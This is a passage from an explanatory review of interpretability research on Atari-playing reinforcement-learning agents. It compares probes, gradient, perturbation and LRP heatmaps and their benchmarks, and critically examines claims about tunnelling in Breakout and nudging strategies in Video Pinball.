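More recent work looks for particular facts in hidden activity. Researchers train a probe, a small model that is often a weighted sum, to read something like the ball's position from that activity. If the probe succeeds on new frames, the activity contains that information. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains why this does not show that the network uses the information, using Othello-GPT as an example. This network learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, and probes could recover the board from its hidden activity. To test whether the network used this information, researchers altered the activity so that the probe read a different board, then checked the effect on the predicted moves.

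In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) applied both methods to two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, for Breakout and Pong. World models learn to predict the next frames of a game and don't choose moves themselves. Zhang trained probes on 10,000 frames per game, with the true positions taken from the console's memory, and scored them by R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative number is worse than that.

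| What the probe read in Breakout | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 | −1.21 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 | −1.22 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | −1.14 |

A probe could read the paddle's position just as well from raw pixels, so the paddle result is almost no evidence of learning. The ball result is stronger evidence, because the same kind of probe failed on raw pixels and on an untrained network.

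Zhang then shifted the hidden activity of IRIS in the direction that the probe associated with each position. Larger shifts produced larger changes in the predicted frame, with a correlation of about 0.97, and Zhang concluded that the network uses this position information. The evidence is weaker than the high correlation makes it seem, because a large enough shift in almost any direction will change a network's output. Zhang measured only how much the prediction changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. The effect was also only a sixteenth as large for the ball as for the paddle.

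Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, deals with this problem by comparing each alteration with a random one of the same size. The study tests small actor-critic agents on abstract puzzles. In the simplest puzzle, the agent sees a string of 0s and 1s, picks about half of them itself, and wins if the number of 1s is even at the end. To do well, it must track whether the count so far is odd or even. Agents trained with a basic form of A2C did no better than random play, and a probe found almost no trace of the count. The best agents trained with PPO reached 80 per cent of the highest achievable success rate, and the probe was right 20 percentage points more often than a constant guess.

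The probe failed on 86 of 103 new puzzles of a harder type, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same state. Most of these failures coincided with low rewards, and high reward without knowledge of the hidden state was rare. This gives some support for inferring knowledge from success, but only in tasks that require the knowledge. Breakout does not require a notion of tunnels, since a program that only returns the ball reliably can score about 400.

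Evidence from the hidden layers of a value-based agent can be circular. *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions* (2025) reports that in a simplified version of Breakout, hidden activity tended to be stronger for the action that would catch the ball. But the method calculates Q-values from the strength of hidden activity, so this result only shows that the better action tended to have a higher Q-value.

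The best evidence of planning inside a game-playing network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines DRC, an actor-critic agent that can do several rounds of computation before each move. Probes detected plans in its hidden activity that predicted the long-term effects of its actions, and altering these plans changed what the agent did. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to play better with extra time to compute. A DQN has no such extra rounds, so the result does not apply to Breakout, but researchers could use the same method there by looking for activity that predicts a shot into the gap, altering it, and seeing whether the paddle moves to a different place.

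A fuller explanation would trace the route from the screen to the move. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, calls such a route a circuit, meaning a set of components and their causal effects on one another. In a Breakout DQN, some filters might respond to a gap, and other units might combine information about the gap and the ball's path, leading to a higher Q-value for one move than another. If researchers have found the right units, switching them off should stop the agent from aiming at the gap without making it miss the ball.

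## How heatmaps of an agent's decisions are made and checked

Most studies of Atari agents look for the parts of the screen that mattered to a move, because tracing the complete route from the screen to the move takes a lot of work. Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, are meant to show these parts. If an agent moves its paddle because of a gap in the bricks, a good heatmap should highlight the gap. But a part of the screen can matter in several senses, and different methods can produce different heatmaps for the same network and screen.

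### Gradient maps

A gradient map shows how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. For an output f and a pixel with brightness x, the score is the size of the derivative:

G = |∂f/∂x|

If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises a Q-value by 0.05, the gradient at that pixel is 5. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all 28,224 of a DQN's inputs (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels). Lapuschkin and colleagues combined the four gradients at each position by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.

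These maps are quick to make but often speckled. To reduce the speckle, a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the screen with random noise added. Greydanus and colleagues make the more basic objection that following the gradient tends to produce pictures that never occur in the game. In Breakout, for example, the ball is either at a given spot or not, and never becomes 1 per cent brighter.

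### Perturbation maps

A perturbation map shows how the output changes when part of the screen is hidden or blurred. Greydanus and colleagues chose to blur, because a plain grey square would add edges of its own that the network might respond to. Their altered frame is

Φ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here I is the original frame and A is a blurred copy of it. M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades towards 0 around it, so the frame is blurred at that spot and sharp everywhere else. The score for the spot is half the squared difference in the outputs:

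S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ)‖²

For the actor of an A3C agent, π is the list of raw outputs, one per action, before the network turns them into probabilities. Suppose the outputs for "left", "right" and "stay" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The differences are 1.0, −0.5 and −0.5. Their squares add up to 1.5, and S is half of that, 0.75. The blur also changes the most probable action from "left" to "right".

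Greydanus and colleagues calculated the heatmap score at every fifth pixel across and down an 80 by 80 frame, which takes 256 separate blurs. They made a second map for the critic, using half the squared change in its single estimate of the future game score.

Squaring removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether the blur made an action more or less likely. The actor's score can also be high when the decision hasn't changed. If a blur raised all three outputs by 1, S would be 1.5, twice the value in the example, but the probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on the differences between outputs.

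A dark area can also be misleading, because the blur affected only the latest frame, while the A3C agents in this study had a memory that carried over information from earlier frames. An agent could therefore depend on the ball's path and still respond little when the ball was blurred. In a preliminary test, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the contents of the memory by 1 per cent, which affected the Pong and Breakout agents most just before the ball reached the paddle.

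Several other methods also hide parts of the screen, but they differ in what they hide and how they score the result:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one small square at a time with a plain colour and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls.
- RISE hides random parts of the screen many times over. A pixel scores highly if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
- LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels and hides random combinations of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the Q-value from the visible patches, and the weights become the heatmap.
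- SARFA looks for parts of the screen that affect the chosen action in particular. It converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how far the chosen action's share falls (Δp). A second number, K, is 1 if the other actions keep their proportions among themselves, and lower if they don't. The score is 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

With SARFA, if hiding the ball lowers the share of "left" by 0.4 and K is 0.8, the ball's score is 0.53. If hiding it also changes the other actions' shares a lot relative to one another, so that K is 0.2, the score falls to 0.27.

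Object masking hides a whole object, for example by painting the ball in the background colour. The result is easy to read, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as an object. A tunnel is awkward to mask because it consists of missing bricks and can only be removed by filling it in.

Perturbation methods need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they work on any agent. Built-in attention requires a network designed with a layer that gives each region of the screen a weight and multiplies the information from that region by the weight before passing it on. The weights are part of how the network decides and can be displayed directly, although they don't show what later layers do with the information. Nikulin and colleagues, who built PPO agents of this kind, compared the weights with records of where human players looked. Maier, Bayer and Krauss point out in *A Differentiable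 Atari VCS* (2026) that human gaze is only a stand-in for what goes on inside the network.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with an output such as the Q-value of the chosen action and divides it among the pixels. It works backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron has some relevance, and shares it among its inputs according to how much each one contributed:

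R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_k q_kj) × R_j

R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and q_ij is the contribution of input i to that neuron. The sum over k adds up the contributions of all the neuron's inputs. For most layers of their DQNs, Lapuschkin and colleagues calculated each contribution by multiplying the input by the weight of its connection and counting negative results as zero.

If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, the positive contributions add up to 4. The first input gets 3/4 of the relevance, or 1.5, the second gets 1/4, or 0.5, and the third gets 0. These shares add up to 2. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of its shares from all of them. Because each layer preserves the total, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the Q-value that the calculation started from.

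Counting only positive contributions makes an input that lowers an action's score look the same as an irrelevant one. If the rule kept the minus sign, the contributions would add up to 2 and the shares would be 3, 1 and −2, which would show that the third input reduced the neuron's activation.

The rule also has to change at the bottom layer. A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so it contributes nothing and would never receive any relevance. In Breakout that would rule out the tunnel, which is black where the bricks used to be. For the bottom layer, Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a rule that divides relevance according to the squares of the weights and ignores brightness:

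R_i = Σ_j (w_ij² / Σ_k w_kj²) × R_j

This rule can make a tunnel light up, but the location is less exact than it looks. The filters in the first layer cover 8 by 8 pixels, and the rule spreads relevance over the whole patch, whatever is in it. A bright pixel inside a tunnel means that some filter covering that pixel mattered, but the filter may have been responding to the edge of the bricks next to the gap.

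### Why the maps disagree about the ball

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared gradient maps with LRP maps of the same Breakout DQNs. The LRP maps marked the ball, while the gradient maps were brightest in the area around it. A network with only two pixels and one output is enough to show why. Suppose the ball is on the first pixel and the second is empty:

| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Gradient | Contribution |
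|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the ball | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Beside the ball | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The output is 1 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 2. The gradient is larger beside the ball because brightening that pixel would raise the output faster. The ball's pixel produced all of the output, so LRP with the contribution rule gives it all the relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain the real maps in the same way, saying that the gradient peaks where the ball would have to be to change the Q-values most steeply.

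Both maps are correct, but the gradient shows how the output would change if the input changed slightly, while LRP shows how the present output came about. Neither directly gives the effect of moving the ball, which would darken one pixel and brighten the other, raising the output from 2 to 5. A blur that spread the ball's light evenly over both pixels would raise the output to 3.5, so a perturbation map would highlight the whole area.

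The choice of heatmap method can determine whether a study finds that an agent focuses on the tunnel. The gradient maps did not highlight the tunnel in any of the DQNs that Lapuschkin and colleagues trained, but the LRP maps did.

### The planted-hint experiment

Nobody knows in advance which parts of the screen an ordinary agent depends on, so there is no known answer to compare its heatmap with. To create one, Greydanus and colleagues added a few pixels at the top of every frame and used their brightness to encode the move that a strong expert agent was most likely to make. They then trained one group of agents to predict the expert's moves from these frames. A control group was trained the same way, but its extra pixels had random values, so those agents had to use the game itself.

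Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at least as well as the human reference. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the agents with useful hints from the controls on video. The heatmaps differed clearly in all three games, with the hinted agents responding strongly to the hint pixels and the controls responding to the game.

This is good evidence that the blur method can find a cue that drives an agent's moves. But this cue was easy to find, because it sat in a fixed place away from the action and directly showed which move to make. A half-dug tunnel is harder to find because it changes shape, lies among other bricks and might only slightly influence the next move. These agents also learned by imitating an expert, so the experiment doesn't test the method on agents trained by reinforcement learning.

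Greydanus and colleagues asked 31 students at Oregon State University to compare a hint-reading agent with a control agent in Breakout. The students watched plain videos of both agents, then the same videos with heatmaps added, and each time said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Plain video | Video with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-reading agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
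| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18. Thirteen of the 31 still gave another answer, even though the heatmaps showed one agent responding mainly to dots outside the game. When asked what the hint-reading agent based its decisions on, 67.7 per cent said the ball after the plain video, and the same percentage said the hint pixels after seeing the heatmap.

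Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from watching twice. More importantly, the survey measured whether people could draw the right conclusion from a map already known to be right, and a wrong map might persuade them just as easily.

### Scrambling the network

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested heatmaps without relying on human judgement. They trained DQNs on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared the five perturbation methods described above: Occlusion Sensitivity, the blur score of Greydanus and colleagues, RISE, LIME and SARFA.

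In their first test, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back one layer at a time. After each step, they made a new heatmap and measured how similar it was to the original. A map that hardly changes can't be showing much of what the network learned. It may just mark edges or bright objects on the screen. They ran the test on 1,000 screens from each game, with three measures of similarity.

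Most of the methods passed. LIME maps stayed similar on one measure, which compares edges, but this does not necessarily mean that LIME failed. It divides a given screen into the same patches every time, so the patches' outlines remain even when their scores change.

The blur score did worse, because its maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer produces the Q-values. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, so the blur itself was not the cause. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value helped. The original formula adds up the changes in all the outputs. Randomising the output layer alters which action each change favours but has much less effect on the total, so the map can stay much the same.

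This weakness matters most for claims about why an agent chose one move over another. It applies less directly to Greydanus and colleagues' critic maps, because a critic has only one output. Huber and colleagues tested DQNs, and their result may not carry over to actor-critic agents.

They did not test LRP, but they cite work by Sixt and colleagues, who found that some methods that pass relevance backwards through image classifiers depend very little on the learned weights. The positive-only rule could have this problem. When no share is negative, each layer in effect averages the relevance it receives, and repeated averaging can smooth away differences that came from the later layers. Lapuschkin and colleagues' LRP maps of the same frames did change during training, so the maps must depend on some of the learned weights, but these could be mainly in the early layers.

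### The worth of the screen and the worth of the move

The second test by Huber and colleagues starts with a completely masked screen and reveals it 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the heatmap ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the network's output should rise quickly. Plotting the output after each step gives a curve, and the area under the curve is the heatmap's score. Heatmaps made of random numbers provide a baseline.

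It is not obvious which of a DQN's outputs to measure. Huber and colleagues point out that a Q-value reflects both how good the current situation is and how good the particular action is. To separate these, they ran the test once with the Q-value and once with the advantage, which is the Q-value of the chosen action minus the average Q-value over all actions.

In the earlier Breakout example, the four actions have Q-values of 20.0, 19.9, 19.9 and 19.8. The average is 19.9, so the best action has an advantage of 0.1. If a tunnel opened and added 3 to every Q-value, the best action's Q-value would rise to 23.0, but its advantage would still be 0.1. A heatmap of the Q-value could strongly highlight the tunnel even though it didn't affect which way the paddle moved. LRP has the same limitation when it starts from the Q-value of the chosen action, because it divides up the whole 23.0 rather than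 the 0.1 advantage that decided the move.

These scores come from the version of the test that masks the screen in black, which is close to the background colour of most Atari games. Each score is an average over 1,000 screens, and higher is better. The researchers tried LIME with three ways of dividing the screen, and only one is shown here. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Game and output measured | Occlusion | Blur score | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
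|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
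| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

SARFA did best on the advantage in every game except Breakout, where LIME beat it, but it did much less well on the Q-value. Occlusion Sensitivity shows the opposite pattern, most clearly in Breakout. There it beat the random map on the Q-value but scored slightly below it on the advantage, which made it worse than random at explaining why the agent made a particular move.

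Huber and colleagues found, for example, that the other methods regularly highlighted the score display, whereas none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. The digits can help a network predict points, but they are very little help in deciding where to move the paddle.

The results also depended heavily on the mask. When the researchers masked the screen with random noise instead of black, every method did poorly on the advantage, and in Frostbite and Space Invaders the random maps beat all of them. Occlusion Sensitivity had used black squares to make its heatmaps, so the researchers also tried grey ones. For the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man, this raised its score with the noise mask from 0.54 to 2.98 but lowered its score with the black mask from 3.08 to 0.32, below the random map. A heatmap made by altering the screen in one way therefore shows mainly how sensitive the network is to that kind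 of alteration.

Poor settings are unlikely to be the explanation. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and picked good ones for this test, with a limit of three seconds per heatmap as the only constraint. A more likely problem is that half-masked screens never occur in the game. Some of the DQNs gave a fully masked screen a higher Q-value than the real one, so a rise or fall in the output does not always mean that useful information has appeared or disappeared.

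### Checking heatmaps against play

Researchers can also test a heatmap on a whole game instead of a single output. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and let the agent play. If the explanation is right, the score should drop sharply, but it should hardly drop when they remove the same amount of something else. This test is more relevant than one on a single output, because a small change in a Q-value may not affect play.

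The unfamiliar screens remain a problem because an agent may play badly just because the picture looks odd. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, reviews one remedy used for image classifiers, in which researchers remove the highlighted parts from all the training images and retrain the model so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. In that test, several heatmap methods did little better than random rankings. According to the study, the results of tests that hide or reveal parts of an image also depend on the size of the parts and on what replaces them, much as Huber and colleagues found for Atari.

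In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) varied the training method and left the screen unchanged. They trained ten agents with each of four methods: the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO, and the value-based methods DQN and QR-DQN. QR-DQN estimates a range of possible future scores for each action instead of one average. They used LRP to measure how much relevance each object in Breakout received. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the relevance in the value-based agents and about 20 per cent in the actor-critic agents.

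If the maps were right, changing the bricks should lower the value-based agents' scores more than the other agents' scores. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and measured the change in score as a fraction of the normal score, so a drop from 200 points to 10 would count as −0.95. For the value-based agents, DQN and QR-DQN, the result approached −1 during training, which means they lost nearly all their points. The A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This rules out the explanation that any change to the picture would lower the value-based agents' scores.

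A further experiment varied the size of the replay memory. DQNs with a small memory had less relevance on the bricks, about 25 per cent, and coped better with the new colours. The link was weaker for QR-DQN. Because the heatmaps and the effect on play changed together in the DQNs, this is some of the best evidence that a heatmap can reveal what a Breakout agent depends on. But all the bricks changed colour, so the results don't show whether an agent uses the shape of a gap between them.

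Beylier and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with gradient maps, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method adapted from Greydanus and colleagues. All three again showed that the value-based agents relied heavily on bricks. The methods agreed less about where the relevance lay. In a custom version of Pong, the three alternatives assigned more than 60 per cent of it to the background, while LRP assigned the most to the objects. Beylier and colleagues treat this as a reason to prefer LRP. But a gradient map that highlights the space beside the ball is counted as marking the background, even when it correctly shows that a ball in that space would change the output. A map that concentrates relevance on the objects is easier to use, but not necessarily more accurate.

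Some recent work defines "fidelity" differently. *ReShap* (2026) replaces the agent with a simpler model that people can interpret, and measures fidelity as the percentage of situations in which the two choose the same action. High agreement doesn't show that the two choose actions for the same reasons. In the planted-hint experiment, both groups of agents learned to predict the same expert's moves, but one group relied on the hints and the other on the game itself.

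Maier and colleagues want to test heatmap methods on a system whose workings are completely known. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradients can pass through every step from the joystick to the screen. The rebuilt console's memory and screen match those of DeepMind's emulator exactly on all 64 games they tried.

Their first demonstration found a false negative in Space Invaders. Pushing the joystick to the right moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient from the joystick to the screen was zero everywhere. The console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, so an extremely small push doesn't change it. A heatmap based on that gradient would wrongly show that the joystick does nothing. When the researchers smoothed the position so that it could change gradually, all of the gradient fell on the cannon. So far they have explained only the console itself and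 have not used this method to test heatmaps of a trained agent.

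## What heatmaps found in Breakout, Pong and Video Pinball

Two studies used heatmaps to describe whole strategies in Atari games. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to DQNs playing Breakout and Video Pinball. Greydanus and colleagues blurred parts of the screen for actor-critic agents trained with A3C, in three games that the agents played well and three that they played badly. Both groups measured what an agent's output responded to and inferred from this what the agent was trying to do.

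### How relevance shifted as Breakout agents learned

Lapuschkin and colleagues trained a DQN on Breakout six times. Each run lasted 200 epochs of 100,000 training steps, and they saved a copy of the network after every epoch. This gave them 1,200 networks, whose play ranged from beginner to skilled.

The researchers recorded 2,000 frames of play by a fully trained network, took 500 from early in the game and 500 from late in it, and showed the same 1,000 frames to every copy of the network. Any change in the heatmaps therefore had to come from the weights. If each copy had played its own games, the ones from early in training would hardly ever have reached a screen with a tunnel.

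They measured relevance on three objects. The ball and the paddle were small rectangles with a margin of two pixels. The tunnel consisted of all the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall. Each object's score was its relative relevance:

r = (relevance on object / total relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels. If the ball's rectangle covers 16 of them and holds 5 per cent of the relevance, r is 0.05 × 7,056/16, or about 22, which means a pixel in the rectangle has about 22 times the average relevance. The rectangle's relevance must be divided by the frame's total relevance because Q-values grow during training, and the relevance LRP assigns grows with them.

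The formula gives a small object a higher score than a large one with the same share. A tunnel of 100 pixels with the same 5 per cent would score only 3.5. Following one object over time is therefore safer than comparing the ball with the tunnel.

The ball's score rose first, before the networks could play even moderately well. The paddle's score followed a few epochs later. The researchers report that the networks began trying to dig tunnels after about 40 epochs, and that the tunnel came into focus on the heatmaps after about 50. The tunnel's score levelled off at around 80.

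Lapuschkin and colleagues explain this order by how long each object takes to lead to a reward. A ball about to hit a brick is soon followed by a point, so a network can link the two without controlling anything. The paddle matters only because the ball it returns will score later, and a tunnel takes many returns to dig. This fits how Q-learning passes value backwards from rewards.

The early part of the pattern also appears in actor-critic agents. Beylier and colleagues trained agents with A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN. In all of them, relevance moved from the bricks and score display towards the ball and paddle before scores noticeably improved.

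The late rise is harder to interpret. Lapuschkin and colleagues read it as a shift to a tunnel-building strategy, but they measured relevance on cleared bricks at the edges of the wall, in a game that most of the networks had not played themselves. A network that had only learned that such gaps come before a lot of points would produce the same curve. Their definition of a tunnel also includes a single missing brick at the bottom of an edge column.

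Some of the rise in relevance on the tunnel may also have spilled over from the bricks beside it, since LRP spreads relevance over patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Beylier and colleagues later found that value-based agents returned their attention to the bricks as a whole late in training. Measuring relevance in the cleared gaps in the middle of the wall would have helped to test this explanation, because a general return to the bricks should raise relevance there too.

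### Smaller networks and larger memories

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other network designs, to see which parts of the network the tunnel depended on.

| Design | Convolutional layers | Hidden fully connected layer | Relevance on ball and paddle | Relevance on tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2015 | 3 | 512 units | Rises early | Rises, then levels off at about epoch 80 |
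| DeepMind, 2013 | 2 | 256 units | Rises about 5 epochs later | Rises in two stages, to a higher level |
| Small | 3 | None | Rises very early | Never becomes important |

Having fewer convolutional layers appears to delay object recognition without preventing more advanced strategies from developing afterwards. Judging by the small network, the hidden layer seems to be the part that makes tunnelling possible.

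The small network may only have missed too many balls to learn tunneling, though. It returned just three out of four. If its misses were independent, it averaged three returns per life, or 15 in a game of five lives. At roughly one brick per return, few of its games would have lasted long enough to open a tunnel, so it had little chance to learn the value of one. Training the same design on recordings of a skilled player would show whether it lacked experience or capacity.

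The size of the replay memory also affected how relevance on the tunnel grew. With room for 50,000 past steps, it began to rise earlier and more gradually than with the usual 1 million, but ended up lower. With room for 5 million, it rose later and more abruptly, and ended up higher.

The researchers' explanation is that a large memory stays full of short, badly played games for a long time, while a small one soon discards them but holds too few examples of good late play. This is plausible because, if every training step adds one experience, the largest memory covers the last 50 epochs and the smallest covers half of one. When tunnels usually start to matter, the largest memory would still contain games from the first few epochs.

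### Inside a single game of Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues also followed a trained DQN through individual games. At first, nearly all the relevance was on the ball, with a brief burst on the paddle whenever the ball came down close to it. When the ball first hit a brick in the third row, it doubled in speed, and the DQN began sending it towards the leftmost column. Relevance was then on the ball and the area of the unfinished tunnel. Once the tunnel was open, a diffuse area of relevance formed above the wall and stayed there even when the ball was below it.

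The researchers took this cloud as clear evidence that the agent was trying to keep the ball above the wall. But the paddle has no effect until the ball comes back down, so the agent can't keep it there. The agent can only influence where its next shot goes.

LRP divides up the whole Q-value, so the cloud is good evidence that the DQN's forecast depended on the space above the wall, but not that this space affected the DQN's choice of move.

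To find phases of play without picking out frames by eye, the researchers used spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a method they developed for sorting large numbers of heatmaps into groups. It shrinks each heatmap, links it to the ones most like it, and looks for sets of heatmaps with few links between them. In its simplest form, the calculation uses the matrix

L = D − W

W has a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair. D lists how many links each heatmap has. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, four heatmaps linked as two pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes the eigenvalues small instead of exactly zero.

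For 931 moments from one Breakout game, two eigenvalues were close to zero. The largest group of heatmaps came from play while the wall was mostly intact. A clearly separate group came from the end of the game, when the DQN had opened the tunnel and got the ball above the bricks. The game frames themselves split into many more small groups.

This confirms that the DQN's heatmaps changed in a few large steps, but not that the agent changed its plan, because the game changed at the same moments. A heatmap that only followed the ball would also look different once the ball was bouncing above the wall.

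### Tunnels in actor-critic agents

Greydanus and colleagues made heatmap videos of A3C agents that had trained for 40 million frames. In Breakout, places where a tunnel was possible lit up within a single frame and stayed bright until the tunnel was finished, which they called a "tunneling mode". They had expected these places to stand out from early in the game onward. In their example, the map showed little activity at first, but 20 frames later it was bright at the far left of the wall and stayed so for the next 70 frames.

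The bright area was on the map for the critic, which only forecasts the score. During training, the critic came to respond to the upper left corner, and the actor to the ball and paddle. Greydanus and colleagues measured a sudden change in what the forecast depended on and inferred from it a change in how the agent was playing. The actor could have been sending the ball to the left for some time before the critic's forecast became sensitive to the gap.

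The change may also have been less sudden than it looks on the heatmap, because the score is half the square of how much a blur shifts the critic's forecast. If that shift triples from 0.1 to 0.3, the score grows ninefold, from 0.005 to 0.045.

Nikulin and colleagues saw something similar in PPO agents with built-in attention. The attention moved to the end of the tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete, and in one design it stayed there after the ball had gone elsewhere. They suggested that the agent treated a shot through the tunnel as a good strategy. This shift in attention might well help the agent use a finished tunnel, but it can't have guided the digging, because it happened only once the tunnel was complete.

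Thus several kinds of agents, examined with different methods, all responded to tunnels in some way. Their responses fit a learned forecast better than a general idea of a tunnel, especially since the bright patch on the heatmap did not follow when Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel in their test of an A2C agent.

### The stalled ball

A DQN that opens tunnels in Breakout can still fail to press fire to launch a new ball, something any beginner manages. When Lapuschkin and colleagues let a trained DQN play without its random moves, the game stalled at step 764.

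About ten steps earlier, the DQN had moved the paddle to the right to meet a falling ball, and the relevance on the paddle had peaked. A smaller peak followed as the ball got past. After that, the paddle sat half hidden at the right edge of the screen with almost no relevance on it, and the DQN kept choosing "right" because the picture no longer changed.

Random moves normally hide this fault. One move in ten is random and one random move in four is "fire", so the agent presses fire by accident about once in 40 decisions. At fifteen decisions a second, that takes less than three seconds on average, so the agent loses a little time and hardly any points.

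Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network had seen too few screens with most of the bricks gone. They argue that people cope with such situations because they understand the rules and can plan. The DQN had learned to press fire early in the game but did not transfer this to the late game, and the researchers regard such transfer as a key element of true intelligence. They accept that digging a tunnel can look like planning many steps ahead, but say one could equally attribute all the intelligence to the design of the training process, which rewards delayed gratification. They think the stall supports that view.

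The lack of understanding is inferred from the repeated move, and a small error in the network's estimates would be enough to explain the stall. Suppose that firing now is worth 10 points of future score. Pushing right changes nothing, so the agent can still fire at the next step, and with γ = 0.99 the push is worth 0.99 × 10, or 9.9. A network whose estimates are off by little more than 1 per cent can therefore rank "right" above "fire". In most situations this would do no harm, because the next screen would be different and the ranking would probably change, but here the screen stays the same, so the error repeats for ever.

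The DQN could thus have stalled even with a nearly correct value for firing. Its Q-values at the moment of the stall would show whether "fire" was a close second or far behind. The episode does establish that the agent could not detect that it was stuck, since its input covers only the last four frames.

### Nudging in Video Pinball

The most surprising behaviour came from Video Pinball. The joystick alone works the flippers, and the joystick with the button held down nudges the table. The DQN that Lapuschkin and colleagues trained steered the ball by nudging and left the flippers out of its play:

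1. It worked the ball towards a rollover target at the top right, which looks like a short pipe. Relevance was on the ball and the target.
2. Using nudges and bounces, it sent the ball through the target exactly four times. Each pass scored points and changed the icons at the bottom of the screen, and those icons also had high relevance.
3. The fourth pass earned an extra ball, and the game offers no further extra balls until the player loses one. Relevance disappeared from the icons and moved to a similar target at the top left.
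4. It nudged the ball across to the left target and bounced it through again and again. Each pass scored as much as a pass on the right and also added to a bonus that the game pays when the ball is lost.

The network kept its nudging below the level that causes a tilt throughout. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the result of the four passes as a score multiplier in the caption of their published paper, but as an extra ball in their appendix. The appendix matches Atari's instructions, according to which a large X at the bottom of the screen marks the extra ball.

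In a recording of about 95 seconds, the DQN spent roughly 30 per cent of the time on the right-hand target and half of it on the left. SpRAy found three main groups of heatmaps, one for the right-hand phase and two for the left-hand phase, depending on whether the ball was high or low. The DQN eventually made a mistake in this recording and had to get the ball back under control after it bounced away, although the published paper describes the scoring on the left as infinite.

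The researchers present the flippers as the clearest example of what heatmaps add. They argue that it is hard to tell from watching that an agent ignores the flippers, but obvious after one game with heatmaps. The flippers did have very little relevance in the heatmaps. However, a simpler way to check how often the agent nudged and how often it used the flippers would be to count its moves with and without the button, since only nudging requires it. The heatmaps show, in addition, that the position of the flippers on the screen had little influence on the agent's choices.

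Lapuschkin and colleagues call the order of play highly strategic, since the agent first secured an extra ball to prolong the game and then switched sides to build up the bonus. It switched after exactly four passes, and the relevance on the icons suggests that it used them to tell how many passes it had made. Pasting the X onto the screen after two passes would test this, because an agent that relies on the icons should switch early.

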